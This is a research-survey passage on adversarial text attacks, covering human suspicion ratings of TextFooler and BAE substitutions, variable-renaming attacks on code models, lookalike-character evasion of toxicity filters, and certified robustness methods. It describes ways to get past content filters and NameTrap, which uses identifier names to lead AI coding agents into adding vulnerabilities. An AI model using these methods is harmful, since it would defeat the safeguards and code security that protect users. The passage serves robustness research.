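*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 603 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and four altered versions of each. Three attacks replaced words, and the fourth, by Pruthi, introduced misspellings.

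| Text | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21–22% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

All the averages were below the midpoint of 3, on the "human" side. The difference between TextFooler's sentences and the originals was not statistically significant. BAE's sentences were the most suspicious, whereas in the earlier survey people suspected BAE less often than TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they are not sure why the order reversed.

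Turning the scores into yes-or-no answers requires a cut-off. If only 4 and 5 count as suspicion, people suspected 27% of the altered sentences. If everything above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, which the researchers describe as closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But with the second cut-off, people also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. Balanced accuracy is about 55% with either cut-off, and about 52% for TextFooler alone, which is barely better than guessing.

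The earlier survey's heavily altered texts could explain only part of the gap, since Morris and colleagues got 69.2% with ordinary TextFooler output from the same collection of reviews. The rating conditions may matter more. Tonni and colleagues' workers rated sentences in batches of about 50, four-fifths of them altered, so they may have become used to odd wording. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants rated only ten texts in the first part, and had to think about sentiment, grammar and clarity before saying whether the texts were suspicious.

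When Tonni and colleagues told a second group of workers that most of the sentences were altered, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the ratings of the originals rose as well. How well people spot altered text therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting. Workers also disagreed with each other, and only 43 of the 315 sentences rated by three workers received the same score from all three.

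### Why a close word can still look odd

Tonni and colleagues found almost no relationship between similarity scores and suspicion ratings, which should move in opposite directions if similarity to the original makes a text less suspicious. BERTScore had a correlation of −0.09 with suspicion. BLEURT, the strongest of the 11 measures they tried, had a correlation of −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

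The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. The attacks had already rejected the least similar texts, and the average BERTScore varied only from 0.984 to 0.986 between attacks. Such little variation weakens a correlation, as do noisy ratings. The researchers did not test USE or cosine similarity between word vectors, but there are good reasons to expect a similar result from those measures.

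Cosine similarity is symmetric, so "annoying" is exactly as similar to "galling" as "galling" is to "annoying". But replacing the common word with the rare one makes a review sound odder, while the reverse makes it sound more ordinary. Surprisal captures this difference by measuring how unexpected a word is, as −log₂ of its probability. In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler's substitutes were typically 12 times rarer than the originals. Judged by frequency alone, they add log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, of surprisal each, while substitutes chosen by people add about 0.9. Nine of TextFooler's substitutions would add about 32 bits, making the text roughly five billion times less probable.

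Readers can also notice a substitution when its register, or level of formality, doesn't suit the text. In one customer review of a guitar capo, TextFooler changed "very cheap" to "exceedingly affordable" and "very quick delivery" to "extraordinarily speedy delivery". The new words are close in meaning to the old ones, but few people write so formally in a review like this.

Other substitutions break up a collocation, words that people habitually use together. TextFooler changed "no strings attached" to "no fetters attached" and "sight gags" to "viewpoint gags". "Fetters" is a reasonable substitute for "strings" when it means something that ties a person down, but the idiom only works with "strings". Word-level and sentence-level similarity scores don't measure whether anyone would write the resulting phrase.

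Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Mozes and colleagues report that the reviews people altered were about as natural and grammatical as the automatically altered ones, even though people used more common words. People also struggle to find a word that is common, close in meaning and natural in the sentence.

Some substitutions pass unnoticed. Morris and colleagues collected votes from ten judges per sentence. Nine thought a human had written "something really rather special", and nine thought so after TextFooler changed "special" to "singular". But five of ten judges suspected an unaltered sentence about "a formula family tearjerker" with "a heavy irish brogue", perhaps because several of its words are unusual. Morris and colleagues proposed calling a text non-suspicious if the share of judges who suspect it stays below a chosen limit, and this sentence would fail at a limit of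 40%.

An attacker can also predict suspicion directly instead of relying on similarity. Tonni and colleagues trained a model on their human ratings, with GPT-4's suspicion scores among its inputs, and its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.515. They then made TextFooler reject any text with a predicted score above 2.5. They tested this on 23 sentences selected because their original TextFooler versions were suspicious, and a majority of five judges preferred the new version for 18 of them. The test was small and used favourable examples, but it suggests that an attacker could reduce suspicion by adding a constraint on predicted suspicion.

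### Changed names, wrong inflections and foreign words

In the follow-up study *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) looked for kinds of substitution that strike people as odd. They used TextFooler to attack a classifier that predicts whether a man or a woman wrote a Trustpilot review. Raters saw 1,800 altered reviews beside the originals, with the changed words in colour, and scored each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

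| Type of change | Example | Reviews | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "the us and china" → "the us and porcelain" | 100 | 3.12 |
| Inflection or part of speech | "technical salesperson" → "technician salesperson" | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | "bill" → "lois" (French for "laws") | 22 | 2.78 |
| All reviews | – | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Only changed names made a statistically significant difference, raising the score by about 0.3 points after the researchers accounted for the other two types. The scores for wrong inflections were about average, and only 22 reviews had foreign words, which is too few to show much. The three types together explained less than 1% of the variation in the scores, so other things mostly determined how different a review seemed.

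These raters judged how close a text was to an original they could see, not how suspicious it looked. On film reviews, where the researchers had both kinds of rating, the correlation between them was 0.58. Even a substitution rated very close to the original can look suspicious. When TextFooler changed "a markedly inactive film" to "a markedly idling film", the new sentence got the best possible score for closeness, 1, but a suspicion score of 4, "probably altered by a computer". A similarity limit is likely to allow this kind of substitution.

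The researchers then added three constraints to TextFooler that reject changes to names, inflections that don't fit the original word, and words from other languages. They tried this on the 449 reviews with the worst ratings (4 or 5), and 247 of them received better ratings. The average rating for all 1,800 reviews fell from 2.82 to 2.54.

Both figures probably exaggerate the improvement. Most reviews had only one rating, so some of the 449 were included because one worker happened to be harsh, and a second rating would tend to be better even if the text stayed the same. The new average also uses the constrained version only where it scored better and the old version otherwise, so it could not have got worse. Collecting new ratings for the unconstrained versions as well would make the test fairer.

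The constraints also let some odd words through. TextFooler changed "a technical salesperson cheers mike" to "a technician salesperson cheers michaela". The constrained attack kept "mike" but produced "a technical marchand cheerfulness mike". "Marchand" is French for "merchant", so the language check missed it. Raters still gave the constrained review a better score, 2 compared with 3 for TextFooler's.

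### Mistakes that readers miss

Psychologists have studied the related question of how often people overlook a wrong or changed word during ordinary reading. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two", even though they knew that the ark was Noah's. This effect, known as the Moses illusion, occurs even when people read the question aloud, so it does not happen because they skip the name. It depends on similarity, because people are much more likely to notice a name that has less in common with Noah.

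Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic Focus and Good-Enough Representations*, showed people a short passage twice and asked whether a word had changed. People found it harder to detect a change from "cider" to a related word, such as "beer", than to an unrelated one, such as "music". The difference depended on linguistic focus, meaning the part of a sentence that its structure emphasises, and people caught more of the related changes when the word was in focus. For example, "cider" is in focus in "What she ordered was cider" but not in "It was she who ordered cider".

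Both experiments support part of the reasoning behind similarity limits. When two words are equally ordinary and both fit the sentence, readers are less likely to notice the one closer in meaning to the original.

But the tasks differ from reading an adversarial text. Sturt and colleagues' readers had just seen the original, so they could compare the new word with their memory of the old one. Someone reading a fake review has no such memory, and has difficulty catching "beer" in place of "cider" because nothing is wrong with "beer".

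The Moses question is a better match, because people see only the altered version. But they detect the error by checking the question against what they know, and a reader seldom knows what a stranger's review ought to say. "Moses" is also a familiar name that suits a biblical question, whereas TextFooler's substitutes are often rare or ungrammatical, and a reader can notice those without knowing the original.

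The Moses illusion also shows that readers can overlook a close substitute even when it changes the meaning. People accept the question although "Moses" makes it wrong. Similarly, readers may not notice when an attack changes "Melbourne" to "Sydney", even though the change makes a news story false. Conversely, a close paraphrase such as "idling" can still look suspicious.

Participants in the adversarial-text surveys knew that some of the texts were altered and were looking for signs of it, whereas Erickson and Mattson's participants were mainly trying to answer a question, which is closer to how someone reads reviews before booking a hotel. Ordinary readers may therefore notice fewer substitutions than the surveys suggest. But attacks often replace the words that matter most to a classifier, and in a review, readers may also focus on these words most, which would make the changes easier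 to notice.

### When it matters whether readers notice

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* states that adversarial attacks need to be imperceptible. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. They argue that security research should start from what real attackers want, but that many papers attack classifiers for tasks with no obvious security purpose, such as sentiment analysis.

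Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter, for example, needs the victim to understand the insult, even if the victim notices strange spelling or extra words. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* calls the requirement that nobody notice a change an unnecessary restriction, and argues that cruder real-world methods are easier to use and preserve the harmful message better. One text in the paper ends with "peace peace peace". The illegal boxing stream with strange cropping, which Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018, also keeps its content intelligible despite a visible change.

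Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that much malicious text has to deceive a person after it has deceived a filter. Their example is a fake news story that an earlier attack had altered until a detector accepted it. The new version referred to "Donald Hobo", which would make it hard for readers to take the story seriously. Tonni and colleagues add the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, since standard security advice is to watch for errors and other signs of poor writing.

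These positions are compatible because they concern different attackers. Someone sending abuse needs the message to keep its meaning, while a scammer also needs to avoid suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves say that the right criteria depend on the use case, and they ask researchers to state which systems they have in mind. Requiring every attack to be unnoticeable would exclude many effective ways of getting abuse past a filter, but dropping the requirement would include phishing emails that few people would fall for.

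A developer may test a classifier's robustness with no attacker in mind, to find out whether it makes mistakes on texts whose correct label is clear. A clumsy sentence can reveal such mistakes as well as an elegant one. For this purpose, TextFooler's 61.5% suspicion rate matters less than how often people labeled its output correctly, which was 85.9% of the time, close to the 88.78% for the originals. BAE's output is much less useful here, although people suspected it less often.

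The surveys measured whether readers thought a text looked altered. For attacks that have to deceive people, it also matters whether readers believe the text less or refuse to act on it, which the surveys did not measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural texts have a negligible effect on people, but their questionnaire did not test this. Participants also suspected about a fifth of the genuine reviews of being altered, and some readers may be persuaded by a review whose wording they find odd. Measuring the harm from a noticeable substitution would require an experiment on what people believe or do after reading the text.

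## Similarity limits for code, characters and other discrete inputs

Attackers also use similarity scores to choose changes to program code, individual characters and lists of bank transactions. In these cases, the embeddings capture something other than word meaning, and the people who see the result look for different things.

| Input | What closeness measures | What has to stay the same | Who sees the result | What the studies below asked people |
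|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names in code | Similar use in code | What the program does | A code reviewer | Whether the new name looks natural and keeps the old meaning |
| Characters | Similar shape | The word a reader makes out | Whoever reads the message | Whether they could read the text |
| Bank transactions | Depends on how the embedding was trained | The customer's real purchases | An analyst or a fraud detector | Nothing, apart from the researchers' own inspection |

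### Renaming variables in code

A variable is a named place where a program stores a value. An attacker can rename it without changing what the program does, as long as they change the name everywhere and avoid names already in use. A function with a security hole still has that hole after the renaming, so "vulnerable" is still the correct label. In ordinary text, replacing a word with a synonym may change the meaning enough to change the correct label.

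Similarity between names matters only to human readers. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, an attack that tries to choose names a programmer would find natural. An earlier attack, MHM, picked names at random from a fixed list. In a short function that checks whether a buffer is empty, MHM changed the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT changed it to `queue`. Both changes fooled the classifier, but a reviewer would probably question MHM's choice.

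The victims were classifiers built on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two masked language models for code. ALERT uses the same underlying models to find its names:

1. It splits each variable name into tokens, so that `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. It predicts replacements for these tokens from the surrounding code and builds 60 candidate names for each place where the variable appears.
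3. It computes embeddings in context for the tokens of the old name and of each candidate, joins each set into one long vector, and compares the vectors by cosine similarity.
4. It keeps the 30 closest candidates, pools the lists from all the places where the variable appears, and removes duplicates and invalid names.
5. It ranks the variables by how much the victim's confidence in the correct answer falls when their names are hidden, adding up the effect over every appearance.
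6. Starting with the most important variable, it tries every candidate and keeps the most damaging one, until the victim's answer changes.
7. If that fails, a genetic algorithm searches for a better combination of renamings.

ALERT has no similarity threshold. It keeps the 30 most similar of 60 candidates, so if a variable has only three good substitutes, 27 worse ones are kept too. Pooling the candidate lists loosens the filter further, because a name that fits one line of the program becomes a candidate for all of them. ALERT also ignores similarity when making the final choice. If several names would change the victim model's output, it uses the first one it finds, whereas TextFooler picks the word that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

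### What programmers thought of the names

Yang and colleagues asked four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience to rate attacks on 100 short C snippets. The raters saw the original and altered code together, with the changed names highlighted. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

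ALERT averaged 3.95 and MHM averaged 1.86, though the paper's introduction gives 2.18 for MHM. A version of MHM that chose from ALERT's candidate names scored only slightly below ALERT, so the improvement came mainly from the candidates rather than the search.

The statement combines two questions, but raters could give only one score for both. A rater might notice, for example, that `queue` is a natural name for a variable but that a queue and a buffer are not the same thing. The researchers also used only code on which all three attacks had succeeded, which may have favoured easy targets that needed few changes.

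*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower ratings for the same attack. GPT-4 scored the naturalness of successful attacks on three models and three tasks, also from 1 to 5, and ALERT averaged 1.94. Six programmers rated attacks too, and their scores for ALERT's examples matched GPT-4's 49% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. Even if the programmers gave the higher score in every disagreement, their average would be about 2.8 at most, so harsher scoring by GPT-4 can't explain the whole gap. The difference in material may explain some of it, since this study included Java code and other tasks.

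Building names from separately predicted tokens can also produce words that don't exist. One attack in the paper changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` in code that GPT-4 scored 2.

Mu and colleagues conclude from low naturalness scores that more than 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are detectable. But GPT-4, which gave the scores, was shown both versions of the code and told that the names had been replaced. Yang and colleagues' raters could also see both versions. These ratings therefore don't measure how suspicious the altered code looks, because that requires showing it to people without the original.

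Which test is more realistic depends on how the code reaches the reviewer. A reviewer sees only the new names in a new file, but usually sees the old and new lines together when an existing file is edited. The reviewer may then ask why a working variable was renamed, however natural the new name is.

### Automatic scores for natural code

Mu and colleagues also checked how well automatic measures matched the programmers' ratings. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients, which should be near 1 for a good similarity measure and near −1 for a good difference measure.

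| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings | 0.44 |
| Edit distance between the two versions | −0.44 |
| Share of names changed | −0.21 |
| CodeBLEU, which compares wording and structure | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | −0.03 |
| A model trained on GPT-4's ratings | 0.68 |

The embedding score was no better than edit distance, which needs no embedding. CodeBLEU scores were almost unrelated to the programmers' judgments, probably because renaming a variable leaves the structure of the code intact. Even so, *XOXO* (2025), which describes an attack on AI coding assistants, cites CodeBLEU scores above 96 as evidence that its altered code is highly natural.

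Context seems to be a better guide to natural names than cosine similarity. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks and found that names predicted from the surrounding code gave the best adversarial examples, followed by names chosen by cosine similarity, with random names the worst. ALERT combines context prediction with cosine similarity, so its ratings can't be used to tell how much the cosine step adds.

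### Attacks on code after ALERT

Requiring natural names makes an attack less successful. In tests by Mu and colleagues, MHM fooled CodeBERT on 37% of examples and ALERT on 11% when the task was to judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. On vulnerability detection, the rates were 42% and 1.7%. *NatGVD* (2025) also describes ALERT as trading some success for naturalness. Its own attack does no renaming and targets models that represent code as a graph.

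*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) takes its substitute variable names from real code, which avoids invented words. It predicts a promising position in the embedding space and tries the names closest to it. As in GAversary, the text attack that searches around a gap, the search doesn't start from the original name, so a name close to the predicted position isn't necessarily similar to the one it replaces.

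A natural substitute can cause an error. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers renamed variables by hand in ten programs that AI models had repaired correctly. In the published example, they changed `plenbytes` to `nbytes`, and the repair model VulMaster no longer added the safety check the program needed. This single example doesn't establish how common such errors are.

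*NameTrap* (2026) renames variables and other identifiers so that an AI coding agent working on the file will introduce a security vulnerability. Across six agents, names chosen to encourage a particular kind of vulnerability succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names. Renaming doesn't change how the existing file behaves, but the code the agent adds can still be vulnerable. The most effective names depend on what they suggest to the agent, so a strict limit on similarity to the original names might exclude them.

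### Characters that look alike

Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter can write "!d10t" instead of "idiot". The new characters need to resemble the old ones in shape, and they have no meaning of their own to preserve. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built an attack called VIPER that replaces each character with probability p, choosing among up to 20 of its nearest neighbours. They defined "nearest" in three ways:

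- **By image:** they drew each character on a grid of 24 × 24 pixels and used the 576 brightness values as its embedding.
- **By description:** they matched characters whose official Unicode names refer to the same letter, such as "a" and "à".
- **By hand:** they picked one accented version of each letter, such as "ĉ" for "c".

The image embedding involves no training, so its cosine similarity depends only on the pixels and can differ from how alike two characters look. Suppose a vertical stroke fills the middle column of a 3 × 3 grid, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank. If the stroke moves one column to the right, the two images share no ink and their cosine similarity is 0, although a reader sees the same stroke. If it stays in place but loses its bottom pixel, the similarity is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. Eger and colleagues note that their embedding also gives a low similarity to large and small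 versions of the same letter. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) found the opposite error, that many of the image neighbours of "Q" don't look like a Q.

Matching characters by their Unicode descriptions can also pair characters that look different. The Cyrillic letter "и" counts as a neighbour of "i" because its Unicode name includes "small letter I", but it looks more like a backwards "n". Character embeddings that a language model had learned from text were even less useful for finding lookalikes. The nearest neighbours of "A" were mostly Chinese characters.

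Eger and colleagues asked six people with native or near-native English to type out the original sentences. Even with p = 0.8, the participants recovered at least 93% of the characters on average under every method. With hand-picked accents, they recovered 75% of sentences perfectly. This was about the same as the 72.5% for unaltered sentences, where the mistakes were copying errors.

People made more errors with image neighbours than with description neighbours, even though only the image method measures appearance. Eger and colleagues suggest this is because an image neighbour may be a different letter, such as "b" for "h", whereas a description neighbour is always a version of the same letter. The image method also changed digits and punctuation, which are harder to guess from context.

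With description neighbours and p = 0.1, the attack lowered the toxicity scores that a classifier for abusive comments gave to 24% of the toxic comments.

These results concern whether people can read the text, not whether they notice the change. Accents are easy to see, but replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" is invisible in many fonts.

### Learning legibility from readers

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, trained models on human judgements instead of assuming that visual similarity makes text readable. They showed 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers two altered versions of the same word, without the original. The workers chose the more legible version or said that both or neither could be read.

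The researchers collected 30,320 of these judgements, covering 7,600 words. After each round, they made the two versions more alike in how many characters had changed and how far the replacements were from the originals, so later comparisons were finer.

They then tested several ways to predict whether a word was legible. The "hard" words had more than 40% of their characters replaced.

| Method | Accuracy | F1, all words | F1, hard words |
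|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replacements and neighbour rank | 68.0% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Cosine threshold on pixels | 78.8% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Cosine threshold on embeddings from a text-recognition model | 82.5% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Text-recognition model trained on the judgements | 86.8% | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The number of changed characters was a poor guide to how noticeable a substitution was. Cosine similarity was a much better one, partly because Seth and colleagues tuned its threshold on their training data. A threshold set by hand, as was usual in earlier attacks, would probably have been less accurate.

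The trained model's lead over the pixel threshold came from both its embeddings and its training on human judgements. On hard words, switching from pixels to text-recognition embeddings raised F1 by about 0.07, and the training added about another 0.07. Both gains were smaller on the full set, which includes many lightly altered words that are easier to classify.

Even the trained model made many mistakes on hard words, and the annotators didn't always agree. The model's F1 score was 0.96 where all three annotators gave the same answer and 0.85 where only two agreed.

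A legible word may be the wrong word. If an attack turns "man" into "ban", a reader who hasn't seen the original will find it legible. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters to reduce this problem. Eger and colleagues' test catches such errors because their participants had to type the original text. But Seth and colleagues showed each word alone, and a sentence would often help readers work out a word that is illegible by itself.

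### Bank transactions

Banks use models to predict a customer's age, or their risk of defaulting on a loan, from a list of their purchases. Each purchase has a code for the type of shop, an amount and a time. An attacker can add purchases by making them but usually can't remove old ones from the bank's records. An extra purchase doesn't change the customer's age, so the correct label for that task stays the same, but a large enough purchase might change their risk of defaulting.

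In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) trained an embedding to predict how many entries differ between two lists, such as purchase histories. Their attack, CASCADA, lowers the classifier's score while keeping this predicted difference small. Two lists are therefore close in this space when few entries differ, largely regardless of whether the differing purchases resemble each other.

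In the data for predicting a customer's gender, each symbol combines a purchase's type of shop, type of transaction and one of ten price bands. Moving a purchase to the next price band replaces one symbol, so it counts as one edit, the same as changing the shop, the transaction type and the price band together.

The formula in the paper also appears to be reversed. It sets the predicted difference to (cosine + 1)/2, but two identical lists have a cosine of 1, so their predicted difference would be 1 instead of 0. This may be only a printing error. The model's average error of 0.15 matters more in practice. It is larger than the effect of one edit, which changes the true difference by only about 0.1 because the lists in the gender data have about ten entries on average.

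CASCADA changed the news headline "jayasuriya hits back for sri lanka" to "snow hits over back for sri lanka", a change readers can judge for themselves. Its edits to medical insurance claims amounted to nearly half the length of the list. The paper says an adversarial change should be undetectable to a human eye, but the researchers didn't show the altered lists to anyone who reviews transactions or claims.

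Other training methods give closeness other meanings. Embeddings learned from which items people choose together could place a tent near a camping stove, but nobody checking a shopping history would mistake one for the other. In an embedding from a model that predicts age, two types of shop may be close because customers of the same age use them.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) call the idea of semantic similarity for transactions "underdeveloped" compared with language. They limited their attacks mainly by the number of purchases changed or added, then trained a neural network to tell altered transaction lists from real ones. The table shows results for one of their two age datasets. Half of the lists were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

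| How the attack chose purchases | Purchases changed or added | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced some with choices from a language model | 5.2 | 62% |
| Replaced some by moving along the gradient to the nearest code | 3.5 | 95% |
| Added some from a language model at the end | 2 | 99% |
| Added some chosen by gradient at the end | 4 | 99.5% |

The attack that changed the most purchases was the hardest to detect, so making few edits doesn't make a list look normal. Choosing the nearest code in an embedding space doesn't either, although results varied between datasets. On the other age dataset, the detector did no better than guessing against either replacement attack.

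Fursov and colleagues' detector easily caught additions at the end of a list on all four of the paper's datasets, even when a language model generated them. The researchers inspected altered lists themselves and judged them realistic, but they didn't ask bank analysts. The detector had trained on thousands of real and altered lists, and an analyst without that training might see nothing odd in two extra purchases.

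## What can be proved about substitutions within a similarity limit

When a changed text x′ passes a similarity constraint, only one thing is certain: its score S(x, x′) is at least the threshold ε. Anyone with the same encoder can check that. The claim that a person would not notice the change needs a further premise:

if S(x, x′) ≥ ε, then a person would not notice the change from x to x′.

This premise is about readers, so only evidence from readers can support it. Papers often leave it unstated. Li and colleagues, for example, want people not to detect altered texts, so they require the meaning to stay the same and enforce this with a minimum USE similarity. This assumes that a high score means the meaning is unchanged and that people won't notice a change that preserves meaning. Either assumption can be wrong. "Two women are standing down" scored 0.93 although its meaning had changed,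 and "a markedly idling film" kept its meaning but looked altered.

A mathematical proof can establish that a model gives the same answer for every text a constraint allows, which is called certified robustness. The proof's usefulness depends on which texts the constraint allows.

### Two ways the allowed set can be wrong

The set of allowed substitutions is too wide if it includes changes that people notice, and too narrow if it leaves out changes that they would not notice. A word-similarity threshold that accepts "voted" for "vote" but rejects many good synonyms makes the set both too wide and too narrow.

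The two errors have different effects on attacks and on proofs:

| Error | Effect on an attack's success rate | Effect on a proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Set too wide | Counts some changes that people would notice | Covers changes that the model may be right to respond to |
| Set too narrow | Misses some changes that people would not notice | Leaves harmless changes uncovered |

A proof about a classifier depends mainly on whether every text in the set has the same correct label, the validity claim described earlier. A clumsy substitution does not weaken the proof if the correct label stays the same.

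### The set that Jia and colleagues certified

Jia and colleagues trained the first models provably robust to a large family of synonym-like substitutions. They started with GeneticAttack's candidates, which are up to eight close neighbours of each word. They then used a language model to score the passage made up of the word and six words of context on either side, and rejected any candidate that lowered the passage's log-probability by more than 5 compared with the original word.

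The allowed substitutes for each word depended only on the original text, so every word could change at once without affecting the options for the others. The claim that the label would stay the same relied on human judgements of GeneticAttack's output, so the proof also depends on an empirical premise.

Checking every combination is impossible for all but the shortest texts. If each of 20 words has eight substitutes, there are nine options per word, including the original, and 9²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer checking a billion texts per second would need about 385 years. The film reviews in IMDB had a median of 10³¹ allowed versions, and one had 10²⁷¹.

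An attack searches a small part of this space. If it finds no error, a better search might still find one.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover every allowed combination of substitutions without checking each text separately. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each number inside the model, layer by layer. If every output within the final bounds gives the correct label, no allowed combination can change the answer.

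Take a toy classifier reading the two-word review "great fun", with two substitutes allowed for each word:

| Position | Allowed words and their vectors | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great (3, 1), superb (4, 2), terrific (4, 1) | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | fun (2, 1), enjoyable (1, 0), amusing (2, 0) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Suppose the layer subtracts the second number from the first for each word and adds the two results. To find the lowest possible total, IBP takes the smallest value of each number that the layer adds and the largest value of each number that it subtracts. For the highest total, it does the reverse:

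lowest = (3 − 2) + (1 − 1) = 1

highest = (4 − 1) + (2 − 0) = 5

The layer then applies an activation function, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP can apply it to the two ends of the interval, which stay at 1 and 5. If the classifier answers "positive" whenever the result is above 0.5, this one calculation proves that it answers "positive" for all nine reviews.

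The bounds can also be too wide. The nine reviews produce totals from 3 to 5, but the lower bound is 1 because the range for position 1 includes combinations, such as (3, 2), that belong to no allowed word. If the classifier needed a total above 2 to answer "positive", it would still classify all nine reviews correctly, but IBP couldn't prove it, so a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

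In a deeper network, this excess can grow at every layer. Jia and colleagues reduced it by training the model on a weighted combination of its ordinary loss and the upper bound on its worst-case loss. They also added a trainable layer that rearranged the word vectors so that a box fitted more tightly around each word and its substitutes. Without that layer, they could not get a convolutional neural network (CNN) above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

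### What the proof covers, and what it costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the method proves that the model gives the correct label for every allowed version. It is a lower limit on the model's true robustness. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find more errors. Jia and colleagues measured both for CNNs on 1,000 film reviews:

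| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under GeneticAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the second model, the true share must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data worked much less well, giving 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy.

Once the model had been trained, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while GeneticAttack took over 3 hours on the same reviews. The main drawback was the eight-point drop in ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues found that the robust CNN was underfitting, since it reached only 86% accuracy even on its training reviews, and that making the network larger did not help.

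IBP has also been hard to extend to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP's intervals grow exponentially with network depth and become too loose to certify BERT.

### Randomized smoothing over synonym sets

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided this problem by treating the model as a black box. They replaced the original classifier with a smoothed one, which answers as follows:

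1. It replaces each word in the text with a random choice from a set of related words, which may include the original.
2. It runs the original classifier on the result.
3. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

The proof relies on the overlap between these random sets. Suppose "great" and "superb" each have a set of 100 words, with 99 in common. If an attacker replaces "great" with "superb", the smoothed classifier draws from almost the same words as before, so the share of votes for any label can change by at most 1 percentage point.

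For several words, the overlaps multiply. If qᵢ is the smallest overlap between word i and any of its allowed substitutes, the vote share for any label can change by at most:

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The attacker can lower the correct label's share by q and raise a rival's by q, so the correct label must lead by more than 2q. With ten words at 0.99 each, q is about 0.096, and the lead must exceed 19 percentage points. With 100 such words, the lead would have to exceed 127 points, which is impossible.

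Long reviews can therefore get a certificate only if most of the overlaps are almost perfect. SAFER achieves this by linking words into groups. An attacker may replace a word with any word whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.8 in a counter-fitted space. The random set is larger and can include synonyms of synonyms, up to K = 100 words. If a linked group contains no more than 100 words, all its members have the same random set, so replacing one member with another has no effect on the smoothed classifier.

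The choice of K involves a compromise, as the results for a CNN on IMDB show:

| K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, but the words they add are less closely related and make the text harder to classify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for linking many unrelated words, and reports that its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% while it gained some robustness. *Text-CRS* (2023) objects to giving every synonym the same probability and uses cosine similarity to decide how often to choose each one. That may make the random texts more sensible, but it doesn't show how readers would react to them.

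### How SAFER's guarantee differs

An IBP certificate is computed from the model's weights, without sampling. SAFER has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, because there are too many possible random texts to classify them all. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 random texts per review and a 1% significance level. With two labels, allowing for sampling error adds about 4.6 percentage points to the lead that the correct label needs. In the ten-word example, the estimated lead would have to exceed 24 points instead of 19.

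A review that is not certifiable has at most a 1% chance of passing this test through random sampling of the classifier's votes. The 1% does not measure how many people would notice the substitutions.

SAFER's proof also covers only the smoothed classifier. The original BERT model can remain as easy to fool as before, so a developer who wants the guarantee must deploy the slower, smoothed version.

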